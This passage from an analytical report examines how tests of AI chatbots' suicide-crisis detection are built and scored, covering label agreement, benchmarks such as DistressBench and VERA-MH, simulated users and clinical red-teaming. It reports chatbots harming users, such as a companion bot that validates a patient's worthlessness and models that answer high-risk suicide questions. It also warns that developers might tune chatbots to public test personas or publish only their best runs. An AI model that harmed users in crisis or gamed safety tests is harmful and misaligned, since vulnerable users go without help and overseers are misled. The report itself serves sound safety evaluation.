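Many labelled tests take their categories from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which clinicians use to grade suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The scale grades thoughts from 1 (a wish to be dead) to 5 (a specific plan with intent to carry it out). Byun and colleagues group levels 1 to 3 as passive ideation and levels 4 and 5 as active ideation. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses four levels based on the same scale: indicator, ideation, behaviour and attempt. It labels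 a post "behaviour" if the writer is considering a particular method, while Byun and colleagues label such a post active ideation. Scores from two tests can therefore be incomparable even if both tests cite the C-SSRS.

Krishnan and colleagues distinguish labels for the harmfulness of a text from labels for the risk to its author. A calm farewell message may break no content rule even when its author is in great danger. The state laws concern users who express suicidal thoughts, so a compliance test needs labels for the risk to the author.

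Clinicians often disagree about such labels. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians chose the same level of suicide severity in only 65.7 percent of comparisons, but agreed 81.7 percent of the time on questions about identifying suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which also used simulated conversations, three clinicians were unanimous on 74.7 percent of 450 ratings.

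Krishnan and colleagues found much closer agreement. Three psychiatrists labelled the same 20 posts, and each pair differed on only two or three of them, never by more than one level. But the psychiatrists had ties to the same hospital, and one of them alone labelled the other 496 posts. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that 20 posts cannot establish how reliable all 516 labels are.

Percentages like these include agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for it:

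κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The three clinicians who checked part of DistressBench had a kappa of 0.640 over 2,908 judgements. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa can be misleading when a label is rare. Some DistressBench criteria cover whether the chatbot reminded the user that it is not a clinician, and only about 5 percent of replies met them. The clinicians agreed on 92.8 percent of these criteria, but kappa was 0.274. Two people who each answered "yes" at random 5 percent of the time would agree about 90 percent of the time. Rein and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which was 0.920. Its correction for chance stays small when a label is rare.

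AC1 has the opposite weakness, as CRADLE Bench shows. Two clinicians independently labelled 60 posts in the last round of double labelling. For past passive ideation, meaning an earlier wish to die that the writer no longer has, AC1 was 0.966 and kappa was −0.017. These figures fit each clinician giving the label to one post, but not the same one. They would have agreed on 58 posts without the label and on none with it. For past self-harm, the figures fit one clinician labelling one post and the other labelling three different ones. Agreement on current risk was much better, with a kappa of 1 for ongoing active ideation and 0.92 for ongoing passive ideation.

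Anyone checking a reference standard for rare crises should ask for the number of crises the clinicians agreed on as well as the overall agreement statistic.

### How wrong labels distort a score

Suppose a system makes no mistakes, but clinicians mislabel 5 percent of the real crises and 5 percent of the ordinary cases. The system will appear to miss every ordinary case that they wrongly labelled as a crisis. The table shows its measured sensitivity at three base rates.

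| Cases in the test | Real crises | Real crises labelled as crises | Other cases labelled as crises | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 1,425 | 49,925 | 3% |

In the first row, the system flags 475 of the 500 cases labelled as crises, and all 25 apparent misses are errors in the labels. The last row uses OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15 percent. At that base rate, if clinicians mislabelled 5 percent of cases, false crises would outnumber real ones. Their error rate on a random sample of users should be far lower, because they would rarely mistake a conversation about homework for a crisis.

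Label errors also limit what a good score can prove. If 95 percent of the labels are correct, a system that matches every label also matches the wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 95 percent. A system that matches 95 percent of the labels could have a true accuracy anywhere from 90 to 100 percent, depending on whether it disagrees with correct labels or wrong ones. No score on this test can show that a system is more than 95 percent accurate, even if it is.

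Labelling errors affect the sample sizes calculated earlier. A claim of sensitivity above 95 percent requires 59 crisis cases without a miss, but if 5 percent of the crisis labels are wrong, a perfect system has about a 5 percent chance of passing.

Test makers can reduce label errors by having several clinicians judge each case. If three clinicians are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97.2 percent of the time. But their errors are not independent if they all work from unclear instructions.

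Rein and colleagues found this kind of problem in their criteria for whether a chatbot had identified the user's distress. Clinicians agreed on only 75.1 percent of them, the lowest figure for any part of the test. Agreement was slightly lower when users stated their distress openly, so subtle messages were not the reason. Rein and colleagues conclude that the instructions left open whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition by acting on it. Adding more clinicians would not settle that question.

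As another remedy, Byun and colleagues had a psychologist re-examine 131 of the 600 test labels because they differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. This could catch the clinicians' errors only where the models had not made the same ones. It resembles the partial verification described earlier, where doctors mainly check patients with abnormal scans. It also favours the models that triggered the review, since a changed label can make one of their wrong answers right. Re-examining a random sample of the other 469 labels would have shown roughly how many errors remained.

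### Recognising different kinds of suicidal thoughts

CRADLE Bench covers suicidal ideation, self-harm and several kinds of abuse, and its labels show whether a crisis is ongoing or past. Of the 600 test posts, 414 describe at least one crisis and 186 describe none. The clinicians labelled only the writer's own experiences, and they generally left a post unlabelled when the evidence was unclear. This cautious standard suits Connecticut's narrow definition of a crisis expression better than Rhode Island's broad one.

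Byun and colleagues tested 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier. The table shows five models' recall, or sensitivity, for each kind of suicidal ideation.

| Label | Cases | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ongoing active | 54 | 91% | 96% | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| Ongoing passive | 77 | 84% | 92% | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Past active | 11 | 100% | 82% | 45% | 55% | 9% |
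| Past passive | 4 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

For ongoing active ideation, the most urgent kind, recall ranged from 56 percent to 98 percent across the 15 models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did best, identifying 53 of 54 cases. That is too few cases to show recall above 95 percent, which takes 93 cases if the system misses one.

Two Llama models and four Qwen models scored zero on past passive ideation, while GPT-5 scored perfectly. There were only four cases, so a model that scored zero could have a true recall of up to about 53 percent, and GPT-5's could be as low as 47 percent. This is also the label on which the two clinicians had not agreed about a single post. These results are weak evidence of how well any model recognises past passive ideation.

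A model can give a crisis post the wrong label and still detect the crisis. If it labels a past wish to die as ongoing, the test counts an error, but a chatbot that made the same mistake would probably still refer the user to help. One can estimate how many crisis posts a model missed entirely from its published precision and recall for the "no crisis" label. GPT-5 labelled about 11 of the 414 crisis posts "no crisis", so it detected some kind of crisis in 97 percent of them. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B both scored zero on past passive ideation, but Llama-3.3-70B labelled only about four crisis posts "no crisis", while Qwen3-8B labelled about 110 that way.

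High sensitivity came with false alarms. By the same calculation, Llama-3.3-70B wrongly flagged about 59 of the 186 posts without a crisis, compared with 23 for GPT-5 and 17 for Qwen3-8B. These totals cover all the crisis types in the test, including domestic violence and sexual abuse, so they don't measure detection of suicidal thoughts alone.

The distinction between active and passive ideation matters more for the escalation duties in states such as Georgia and Oregon, where the response depends on how severe or persistent the crisis is. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for harmful content, on their 516 posts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.860 for separating the two more severe levels from the two milder ones. When sorting posts into all four levels, its average F1 score was only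 0.395, partly because it put too many posts in the most severe level.

A language model did better, at 0.562, when its prompt explained the levels in clinical terms. The psychiatrist who wrote that prompt also wrote the definitions and labelled the posts. He finished the prompt before labelling anything, so he could not have fitted it to his labels, but the score still partly measures how well a model follows one clinician's view.

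*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on identifying the type of crisis, suicide severity and escalation. Half were general models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and half were built for mental health or medicine. GPT-5.1 did best on severity and escalation, and the older GPT-4o-mini did best at identifying the type of crisis. The mental-health models did worse than the general ones on all three tasks, and the specialised models tended to underestimate severity. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model built for mental health detects crises better than a general one.

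Most of the 12 models often classified violent thoughts as no crisis. This is particularly concerning in Connecticut, where the law also covers imminent physical violence.

### From recognising a crisis to offering help

DistressBench, released in October 2026 by researchers at the data company Scale AI, tests chatbots' complete replies. It contains 718 English conversations about suicide, self-harm and related distress, such as grief, psychosis and uncontrolled anger. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all the others.

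Each conversation has its own list of criteria, such as acknowledging the user's pain or giving the number of the 988 lifeline. A language model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians then rewrote 88.5 percent of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. The score is

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

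If a conversation had only two criteria, acknowledging pain (weight 12) and giving the 988 number (weight 18), a reply that met only the first would score 12/30, or 40 percent. Three language models judge whether a reply meets each criterion, and the majority decides.

Rein and colleagues tested 25 models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4 percent, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6 percent and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9 percent. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2 percent, mainly because it often failed to detect the crisis.

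Reference replies by clinicians scored 98.7 percent, which shows that the criteria are achievable. The clinicians could see the criteria while writing and usually started from a model's draft, so their score is not a fair measure of how people would do. Muse Spark 1.2 typically wrote 747 words, against 320 for the median model, and fell to seventh place when Rein and colleagues adjusted scores for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a reply needs some extra words to name a crisis line or set out a safety plan.

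Models often recognised a crisis but responded incompletely. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one resource action the clinicians had specified. The strongest model did so in 15.9 percent.

Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with these incomplete replies and found that the model directed the user to some form of human help, such as a friend or a therapist, in 94.5 percent, but named a crisis line or emergency service in only 77 percent. The remaining 23 percent matter most for the referral duties in the state laws. They amount to about 8 percent of all the conversations in which the models fully recognised the crisis (0.23 × 0.353). Not all of them would breach a statute, because some of the test's users are lonely, grieving or angry without mentioning suicide.

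Claude Fable 5 returned no text in its final turn in 7.5 percent of attempts. The rate was 34.2 percent in conversations where distress escalated, but only 0.8 percent in those about suicide planning. Rein and colleagues traced the empty replies to a filter somewhere in the service they used to reach the model, but could not tell who operated it. Many older safety tests would pass an empty reply because it contains nothing harmful, even though a user in crisis would have received no referral.

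On the resource criteria, the best model scored 86.6 percent and the median model 70.3 percent. If an operator with a weak system argued that nothing better was available, a plaintiff could cite these scores in reply. The operator would then have to explain its choice of model, or show that a separate classifier or automatic notification made up for the difference.

### Questions graded by risk

In August 2025, McBain and colleagues at the research organisation RAND published a study in *Psychiatric Services* of how chatbots answer questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians rated the risk of 30 questions on a five-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings (Petrova, 2025, *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions study finds*). The researchers then put each question 100 times to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, collecting 9,000 responses,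 according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

The score was the share of responses that answered the question directly. ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk questions, such as those about regional suicide rates, and no chatbot directly answered very-high-risk ones. At the levels in between, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the clinicians' risk levels, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025). 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds* reports that ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78 percent of the time.

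Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test with newer models and found no steady improvement. On the high-risk questions, GPT-5 answered directly 34 percent of the time, GPT-5.1 79 percent and GPT-5.2 56 percent. On the very-high-risk questions, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never answered directly, while GPT-5.1 did so 14 percent of the time, almost entirely because of one question. Ash, a chatbot made by a company that employs several of the researchers, did better on the same test. Although the researchers repeated each question, all these averages come from only five high-risk questions and six very-high-risk ones.

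It is also hard to judge from a direct answer whether a chatbot is safe. Euronews (2025) gives an example of a medium-risk question, a request for guidance for someone having suicidal thoughts. Refusing to answer could leave the person without help, while a good answer would be direct and include a crisis line. The RAND score does not distinguish that answer from a direct one without a crisis line, so it cannot show whether a chatbot meets a referral duty.

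### From test cases to real users

Fixed cases are best suited to comparing systems under the same conditions. Rein and colleagues ran each model three times, and no model's score varied by more than 1.3 percentage points. They also had three different language models regrade one set of replies. The ranking barely changed, but scores fell by 4.5 points on average, and the median dropped from 71.4 to 66.6 percent. If a regulator set a pass mark of 70 percent, the median model would pass with the first group of graders and fail with the second, so a rule based on such a test would have to specify the graders as well as the cases.

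Most of these tests examine a language model given a short general instruction. A companion app may add a persona, a memory of past conversations, a crisis classifier and its own notifications. An app built on GPT-5 could therefore score differently from GPT-5 itself on CRADLE Bench, so the operator would have to run the cases through the finished product.

The cases may also differ from what the app's users write. People who post in a Reddit forum about suicide have already chosen to discuss it, and they often explain their situation at length. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every day may instead rely on earlier conversations. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who set up a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered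 crisis resources. A test of isolated posts cannot include a case like this, because the message can't be interpreted without the earlier conversation.

Crises are far more common in these tests than in real use. They make up 69 percent of the posts in CRADLE Bench, and every post that Krishnan and colleagues collected came from a forum about suicide. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using the mix of labels in their set to predict how many alerts a system would raise. Specificity may also differ in real use. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the CRADLE Bench posts that contained no crisis, but many of those posts were about depression, loneliness or trauma. It would probably make fewer such errors in conversations about recipes or films, though the test does not measure how many fewer.

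Short cases also leave out much of what happens in a long conversation. CRADLE Bench uses single posts, the RAND study uses single questions, and DistressBench rarely goes beyond three user messages. The average score on DistressBench was 68.5 percent for conversations with several messages and 74.2 percent for those with one, although the longer ones may simply be harder. The user's messages are also fixed, so the test cannot show how a user would react to a poor reply. An operator would need longer cases to test the repeat responses that Oregon and Connecticut require.

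DistressBench is in English and assumes American crisis services. Krishnan and colleagues also used only English posts. An operator whose users write in Spanish would need separate evidence for those users.

Published cases become less useful as tests because developers may train new models on them, deliberately or by accident. The Reddit posts that Xiong and colleagues used in 2026 to test how models judge suicide severity had been public, with their labels, since 2019. A model that had seen them in training could repeat the right answers without being any better at judging new posts.

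Krishnan and colleagues reduced the risk that models had already learned from the test cases by collecting posts in May 2026, long after the release of some of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o. Rein and colleagues published only half of their conversations. If a later model does much better on the public half than on the private one, it has probably learned from the published cases. However, outsiders cannot check the private labels. A regulator with its own private test would need independent clinicians to check the labels and would have to replace cases that became public.

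## Simulated conversations and red-teaming

The fixed cases above mostly end after one to three user messages, while people can talk to a companion chatbot for weeks. A user may reveal suicidal thoughts so gradually that no single message is enough to recognise them. The chatbot's behaviour can also change, because it generates each reply from text that includes its earlier ones. *The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* points out that each exchange can look harmless while the sequence leads the person towards a worse state. According to *It is the journey not the destination*, clinicians increasingly describe a minority of users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, yet safety tests mostly score the end of a short scripted dialogue.

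Testers can study longer conversations by following a script or by having a second language model play the user. They can run thousands of these conversations before release without exposing anyone in distress to an untested system. The results depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones and on whether the grader, usually another language model, judges the replies correctly.

### Behaviour after the first reply

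Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined referrals up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7 percent of conversations they did so in the first reply. A test of first replies alone would not have shown how much they differed after a refusal. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals.

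A chatbot that stops making referrals may still be responding to the risk. The four Claude models seldom repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated the referral almost every time, but after the change of subject it asked about safety in only 0.7 percent of its replies. Nepal and colleagues say nobody yet knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

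These results are relevant to the repeat duties in Oregon and Connecticut, which apply only if the user expresses crisis again after the referral. The refusals that Nepal and colleagues quote, such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", do not express crisis, so the results do not show a breach. To test compliance, the script would have to include a further expression of crisis after the referral.

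In a preregistered study, *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) found that the course of a conversation made models worse at detecting suicidal thoughts relative to clinicians. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports tests of nine chatbots with simulated users, in which risk typically built up over several turns in ways that single-turn tests are unlikely to reveal.

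When testers paste a transcript into one prompt, they may not reproduce a real conversation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* by comparing a message on its own, a single prompt containing the earlier messages, and a real exchange that included the chatbot's own replies.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's behaviour and kept everything else the same. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. At set points, such as when the chatbot offered help, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different reply from the teenager, who might accept help in one copy and decline it in another. This produced 983 versions of the scenarios. Testing 18 chatbots, each with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager,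 produced 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges.

The chatbots failed to respond adequately in 52 percent of cases where the signs of suicide risk were indirect. The instruction about teenagers, which also told the chatbot to put safety first, did not change this rate, though it lowered the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent.

The 52 percent is a failure rate per scenario, not per conversation. Mock and colleagues count a scenario as failed if the chatbot fails in any version of it, and a scenario has about nine versions on average. If nine versions failed independently, a failure rate of 8 percent per conversation would produce a rate of about 52 percent per scenario. Versions of one scenario share their opening, so they probably tend to fail together, and the rate per conversation could be much higher than 8 percent.

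Nine of the chatbots also provided their reasoning, the text a model generates before it replies. In opening turns, this text left out a warning sign only about 1 percent of the time, but in another 30 percent of cases it mentioned the sign without treating it as a risk. Replies failed only slightly less often when the reasoning noted a risk but did not plan every required action (58 percent) than when it did not note the risk at all (66 percent). These figures cover every type of risk in the test and rely on labels assigned by a language model.

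A single grade for a whole conversation can hide a late detection, so the rubric in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) grades every turn. It rates the user's risk on a five-level scale and records whether the chatbot recognised that risk fully, partly or not at all. A tester can then count the messages between the user's first expression of crisis and the chatbot's first adequate response.

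### How VERA-MH works

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Its developers work at the mental-health company Spring Health. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has three steps.

First, a language model plays a user, working from one of 100 personas. Each persona has an age, a history, a level of suicide risk and a degree of openness about that risk. Thirty personas are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk as a control group. The recommended settings are two conversations per persona, or 200 in total, with at most 30 turns each.

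Next, another model grades each conversation on five dimensions: whether the chatbot detects potential risk, asks questions to confirm it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and keeps to the proper limits of an AI. The grader works through a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, with the most serious faults first. If it finds a fault, it rates the chatbot "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal" on that dimension and moves on to the next. It gives a rating of "best practice" only if it finds no fault. If the user never says anything that indicates risk, the rating is "not relevant".

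Finally, the program adds up the ratings and reports the share of each rating on each dimension, without combining them into a single score.

Belli and colleagues estimate that evaluating one chatbot costs about $220. At that price, an operator could hardly argue that testing goes beyond reasonable efforts.

A good VERA-MH result would still not prove that an operator complies. Each conversation starts afresh, so the test cannot measure whether the system keeps track of a referral it made last week. VERA-MH also examines only the text of the chatbot's replies and ignores pop-ups, so an app that displays the 988 number in a separate notification could satisfy New York's referral clause and still get a poor rating. Belli and colleagues warn against using the detection rating alone to measure accuracy.

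The test also provides little information about false alarms, because only 20 of the 200 conversations involve a user at no risk. If the chatbot raises no false alarms in those 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If both conversations with a persona always turned out the same way, there would be only ten independent cases, and the upper limit would be 26 percent.

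### Checking the automated grader

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compares the automated grader with clinicians, using an earlier version of VERA-MH with ten personas. The researchers simulated 90 conversations, 30 each with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it involved. Agreement among them was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa. Agreement with the clinicians' majority rating was 0.81 when GPT-4o was the grader and between 0.77 and 0.82 for the other three graders.

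The graders therefore agreed with the majority about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. They did less well on the most serious faults, matching the majority in only 77 to 85 percent of the cases it rated as having a high potential for harm. Agreement was also lower for users who were less open about their thoughts, whose crises are the hardest to detect, though these subgroups were small.

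Grading errors have different effects on good and bad chatbots. Let f be the true share of ratings that should be "high potential for harm", d the share of these that the grader finds, and e the share of other ratings that it wrongly marks as harmful. The test will report

measured failure rate = d × f + e × (1 − f)

The study's counts for GPT-4o, compared with individual clinicians, suggest a detection rate d of about 0.80 and a false-alarm rate e of about 0.06. The clinicians gave the worst rating about 24 percent of the time. At that rate, missed failures and false alarms roughly balance, so the measured rate is also about 24 percent. For a much safer chatbot with a true rate of 2 percent, the measured rate would be 7.5 percent, and about four in five of the reported failures would be grading errors. Clinicians would have to check a sample of the reported failures and some of the conversations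 that passed.

Missed crises can also go uncounted, because the grader decides both whether the user expressed a risk and whether the chatbot detected it. If both the grader and the chatbot miss an indirect remark, the grader rates the conversation "not relevant" and it drops out of the results. GPT-4o gave this rating 14.4 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the clinicians.

The clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health concerns, but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The researchers had told each simulated user how open to be about suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians' impression matched that instruction in just 36.5 percent of ratings. A report that a chatbot does well with "low-disclosure" users would therefore need evidence that those users really disclosed little. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health. None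 of the ten personas was under 18, so the study does not show how well the grader would work for teenagers.

Mock and colleagues checked their grader on simulated teenagers. It matched the majority of clinicians on 91 percent of 612 judgements, but most of these concerned whether a criterion applied. On the 58 judgements about the quality of a reply, alpha was only 0.66.

### Automated clinical red-teaming

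In red-teaming, testers deliberately search for inputs on which a system fails. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) automated this for therapy conversations, using 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. The model playing each patient rates states such as hopelessness from 1 to 5 and updates the ratings after every message. Each patient attends up to four weekly sessions. Between sessions, the model writes an account of the patient's week, which may include a relapse, dropping out of therapy or suicide.

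The researchers tested six "therapists":

- ChatGPT with almost no instructions
- ChatGPT with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, a counselling method, and for handling crises
- Gemini with the same detailed instructions
- the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI
- a deliberately harmful chatbot
- a printed self-help booklet, which the patients "read"

Each therapist had 30 patient pairings, and 720 sessions were planned in total. Only 369 took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

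The two systems with detailed instructions assessed risk in a crisis more often than Character.AI did. The researchers found that the ChatGPT and Gemini systems did not differ significantly in how often they tried to reduce the immediate danger. The transcripts also show how a long conversation can go wrong even when no single reply contains an obvious error. In the Character.AI sessions the researchers examined, the chatbot adopted a patient's bleak metaphors, elaborated on them turn by turn, and eventually confirmed the patient's sense of worthlessness.

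The comparison of overall harm is weaker evidence. ChatGPT with almost no instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes, 217, and the booklet had the most, 489, but these totals cover every session each patient attended. The published regression results imply that 17 of the 30 patients using this version of ChatGPT left after the first session, compared with two using the booklet. The booklet's patients therefore had more time in which harm could be recorded. In the first session alone, the booklet had the fewest adverse outcomes. All of these outcomes are also a language model's predictions about imaginary people, so they cannot show how many real users a chatbot would harm.

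### The 40-case check of crisis detection

This study counts crises by using another language model to classify each patient message as one of three types of crisis or as "no crisis". Steenstra and colleagues tested this detector on 40 Reddit posts, ten from each category, and report 93 percent accuracy. For the "no crisis" label, precision was 0.77 and recall was 1.00, which they describe as a slight tendency towards false positives and a desirable bias in clinical monitoring.

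A recall of 1.00 for "no crisis" means that all ten posts without a crisis received that label. A precision of 0.77 means that these ten made up 77 percent of the posts with the label, so 13 posts received it (10/13 ≈ 0.77), including three that described crises. The low precision therefore reflects missed crises, not false alarms. The recall for each crisis category shows which categories the three missed posts belonged to.

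| True category | Posts | Correct label | Wrongly labelled "no crisis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm to self | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Imminent harm to others | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe psychological decompensation (such as acute psychosis) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| No crisis | 10 | 10 | – |

The detector raised no false alarms and missed three of the 30 crises, for a sensitivity of 90 percent (exact 95 percent interval, 73 to 98 percent). It found all ten posts about imminent harm to self, but with so few cases its true sensitivity for them could be as low as 69 percent. Its specificity was 100 percent, also with a lower limit of 69 percent. Its only errors were the dangerous kind, missed crises, so a regulator who accepted the published interpretation would wrongly think that it errs on the side of caution.

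These misses also affect the main results. Another grader checks whether the chatbot responded properly, but only after the detector has flagged a crisis, so the statistics leave out bad responses to crises the detector missed.

### Coverage as a grid

An operator may claim that its tests cover a wide range of users. A tester can make this claim checkable by listing the ways in which crisis conversations differ and counting the combinations. The table shows a small example.

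| Dimension | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Risk type | Wish to be dead; active suicidal thoughts; self-harm without suicidal intent | 3 |
| Explicitness | Open; indirect | 2 |
| Age | Under 18; adult | 2 |
| Language | English; Spanish | 2 |
| Length | Up to 5 user messages; more than 50 | 2 |
| Setting | Ordinary conversation; fiction or role-play | 2 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 cells. One cell, for example, contains adults who hint at active suicidal thoughts in Spanish, late in a long role-play. To claim a sensitivity above 95 percent in every cell, the tester needs at least 59 independent cases per cell, or 5,664 in total, and the chatbot must detect them all. For a claim of 99 percent, the total is 28,704. Treating one dialect of English as a third language would raise the number of cells to 144 and the total for the 95 percent claim to 8,496.

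Even a system with a true sensitivity of 99 percent in every cell would miss at least one of its 59 cases in about 43 of the 96 cells. The weaker claim that sensitivity is above 80 percent needs only 14 cases per cell, or 1,344 in total, if the system detects all of them.

Simulation can fill such a grid. At VERA-MH's estimated cost per conversation, 5,664 conversations might take around $6,000 of computing. If a clinician needed ten minutes to check each one, the review would take 944 hours. Each of the 59 cases in a cell would also need a different persona.

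A large test can still have few cases in an important category. Mock and colleagues ran 16,271 conversations without the instruction about teenagers, but their figure for indirect suicide risk is based on about 24 scenarios per chatbot. VERA-MH and the refusal study by Nepal and colleagues are in English only, although *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which also used virtual patients, reports that language and culture affect the form and timing of safety failures. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* uses 20 turns because most conversations in its pilot tests had converged by about turn 15. That convergence may reflect the limits of the simulated users, and it is weak evidence about people who return to the same companion every day.

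An operator should therefore publish the grid with the number of independent cases and misses in each cell, including empty cells. The operator can then focus testing on the cells where crises are most common or a miss would do the most harm.

### What a failure proves, and what remains unfound

A single reproducible failure proves that the system does not detect every crisis, and the operator can start fixing that weakness. The failure does not show how often users run into the problem.

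A test without failures can be used to estimate a system's failure rate only if the sampling method is known. If testers draw 300 crisis conversations at random from a defined population and the system handles all of them correctly, the rule of three implies that its failure rate in that population is probably below 1 percent. If a red team instead chooses 300 inputs that it thinks might cause trouble and finds no failures, the rule does not apply because the inputs are not a random sample. The team may have missed failures because it was unlucky or unskilled, or because it tested the wrong kinds of input.

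Representative testing estimates how often the system fails, using cases that follow the mix found in real use. In adversarial testing, testers look for the worst behaviour they can find, which may be rare. An operator that reports a red team's failure rate as its error rate will therefore usually make the system look worse than it is. If it runs only representative tests, however, it may never encounter a rare but severe failure.

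Some published tests do not fit their labels. Steenstra and colleagues call their method red-teaming, but they matched the mix of simulated patients to a national survey of people with alcohol dependence, so nine of the 30 runs used the most common type of patient and three used the rarest. VERA-MH simulates ordinary-looking users, but 90 percent of them are at some risk of suicide, so its overall results do not estimate the failure rate among all users.

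Two statistical methods give a rough idea of what a test has not yet found. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once:

chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once / conversations tested

If 500 simulated conversations reveal 12 kinds of failure, and five of those kinds appear only once, the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is about 5/500, or 1 percent. If real conversations followed the same pattern, a service with a million similar conversations a week would thousands of times encounter kinds of failure not seen in the test. The estimate is valid only for further conversations drawn in the same way.

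The other method, capture–recapture, comes from counting wild animals and requires two teams that search for failures separately. If one team finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. If the teams use similar methods, they tend to find the same easy failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Using teams with different backgrounds, such as clinicians and security testers, would make the estimate more credible.

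Steenstra and colleagues instead used a saturation analysis, which tests whether more simulations would still narrow the confidence intervals. They had 30 patient pairings and found that 23 were enough for even the most variable measure. But the analysis resampled the same 30 pairings, so it could not reveal a failure that none of them contained. It treated events that never occurred as saturated after a single pairing, though zero events in 30 pairings is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5 percent. Steenstra and colleagues acknowledge that saturation does not prove a system "categorically safe" or rule out rare risks outside the patients they modelled.

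VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, which makes answers harder to memorise than with published fixed cases. However, its 100 personas are fixed and public. Belli and colleagues warn that developers could tune a chatbot to these personas, or run the test several times and publish the best result. An outside tester can guard against both by writing new personas and recording every run.

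## Operators' records and court cases

Most of the tests above use cases that someone wrote, selected or simulated. Operators hold records of what real users wrote and how the chatbot replied, which are the most direct evidence of how detection works in practice. Outsiders learn about these records mainly from lawsuits and from figures that operators publish, either by choice or because a law requires it.

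### Figures that operators publish

The OpenAI post that estimated the 0.15 percent base rate also reports how well ChatGPT replies to users in crisis. The figures describe an update to GPT-5, which was then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI deployed the update on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A "compliant" reply fully follows OpenAI's own guidelines for conversations about suicide and self-harm.

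| Figure | What it is based on | Who judged | What OpenAI did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a given week | OpenAI's own analysis | Number of users; error rates of the detection method |
| 65% fewer non-compliant replies | ChatGPT in use, after the update and other new safeguards | Not stated | The rate before or after; number of replies examined |
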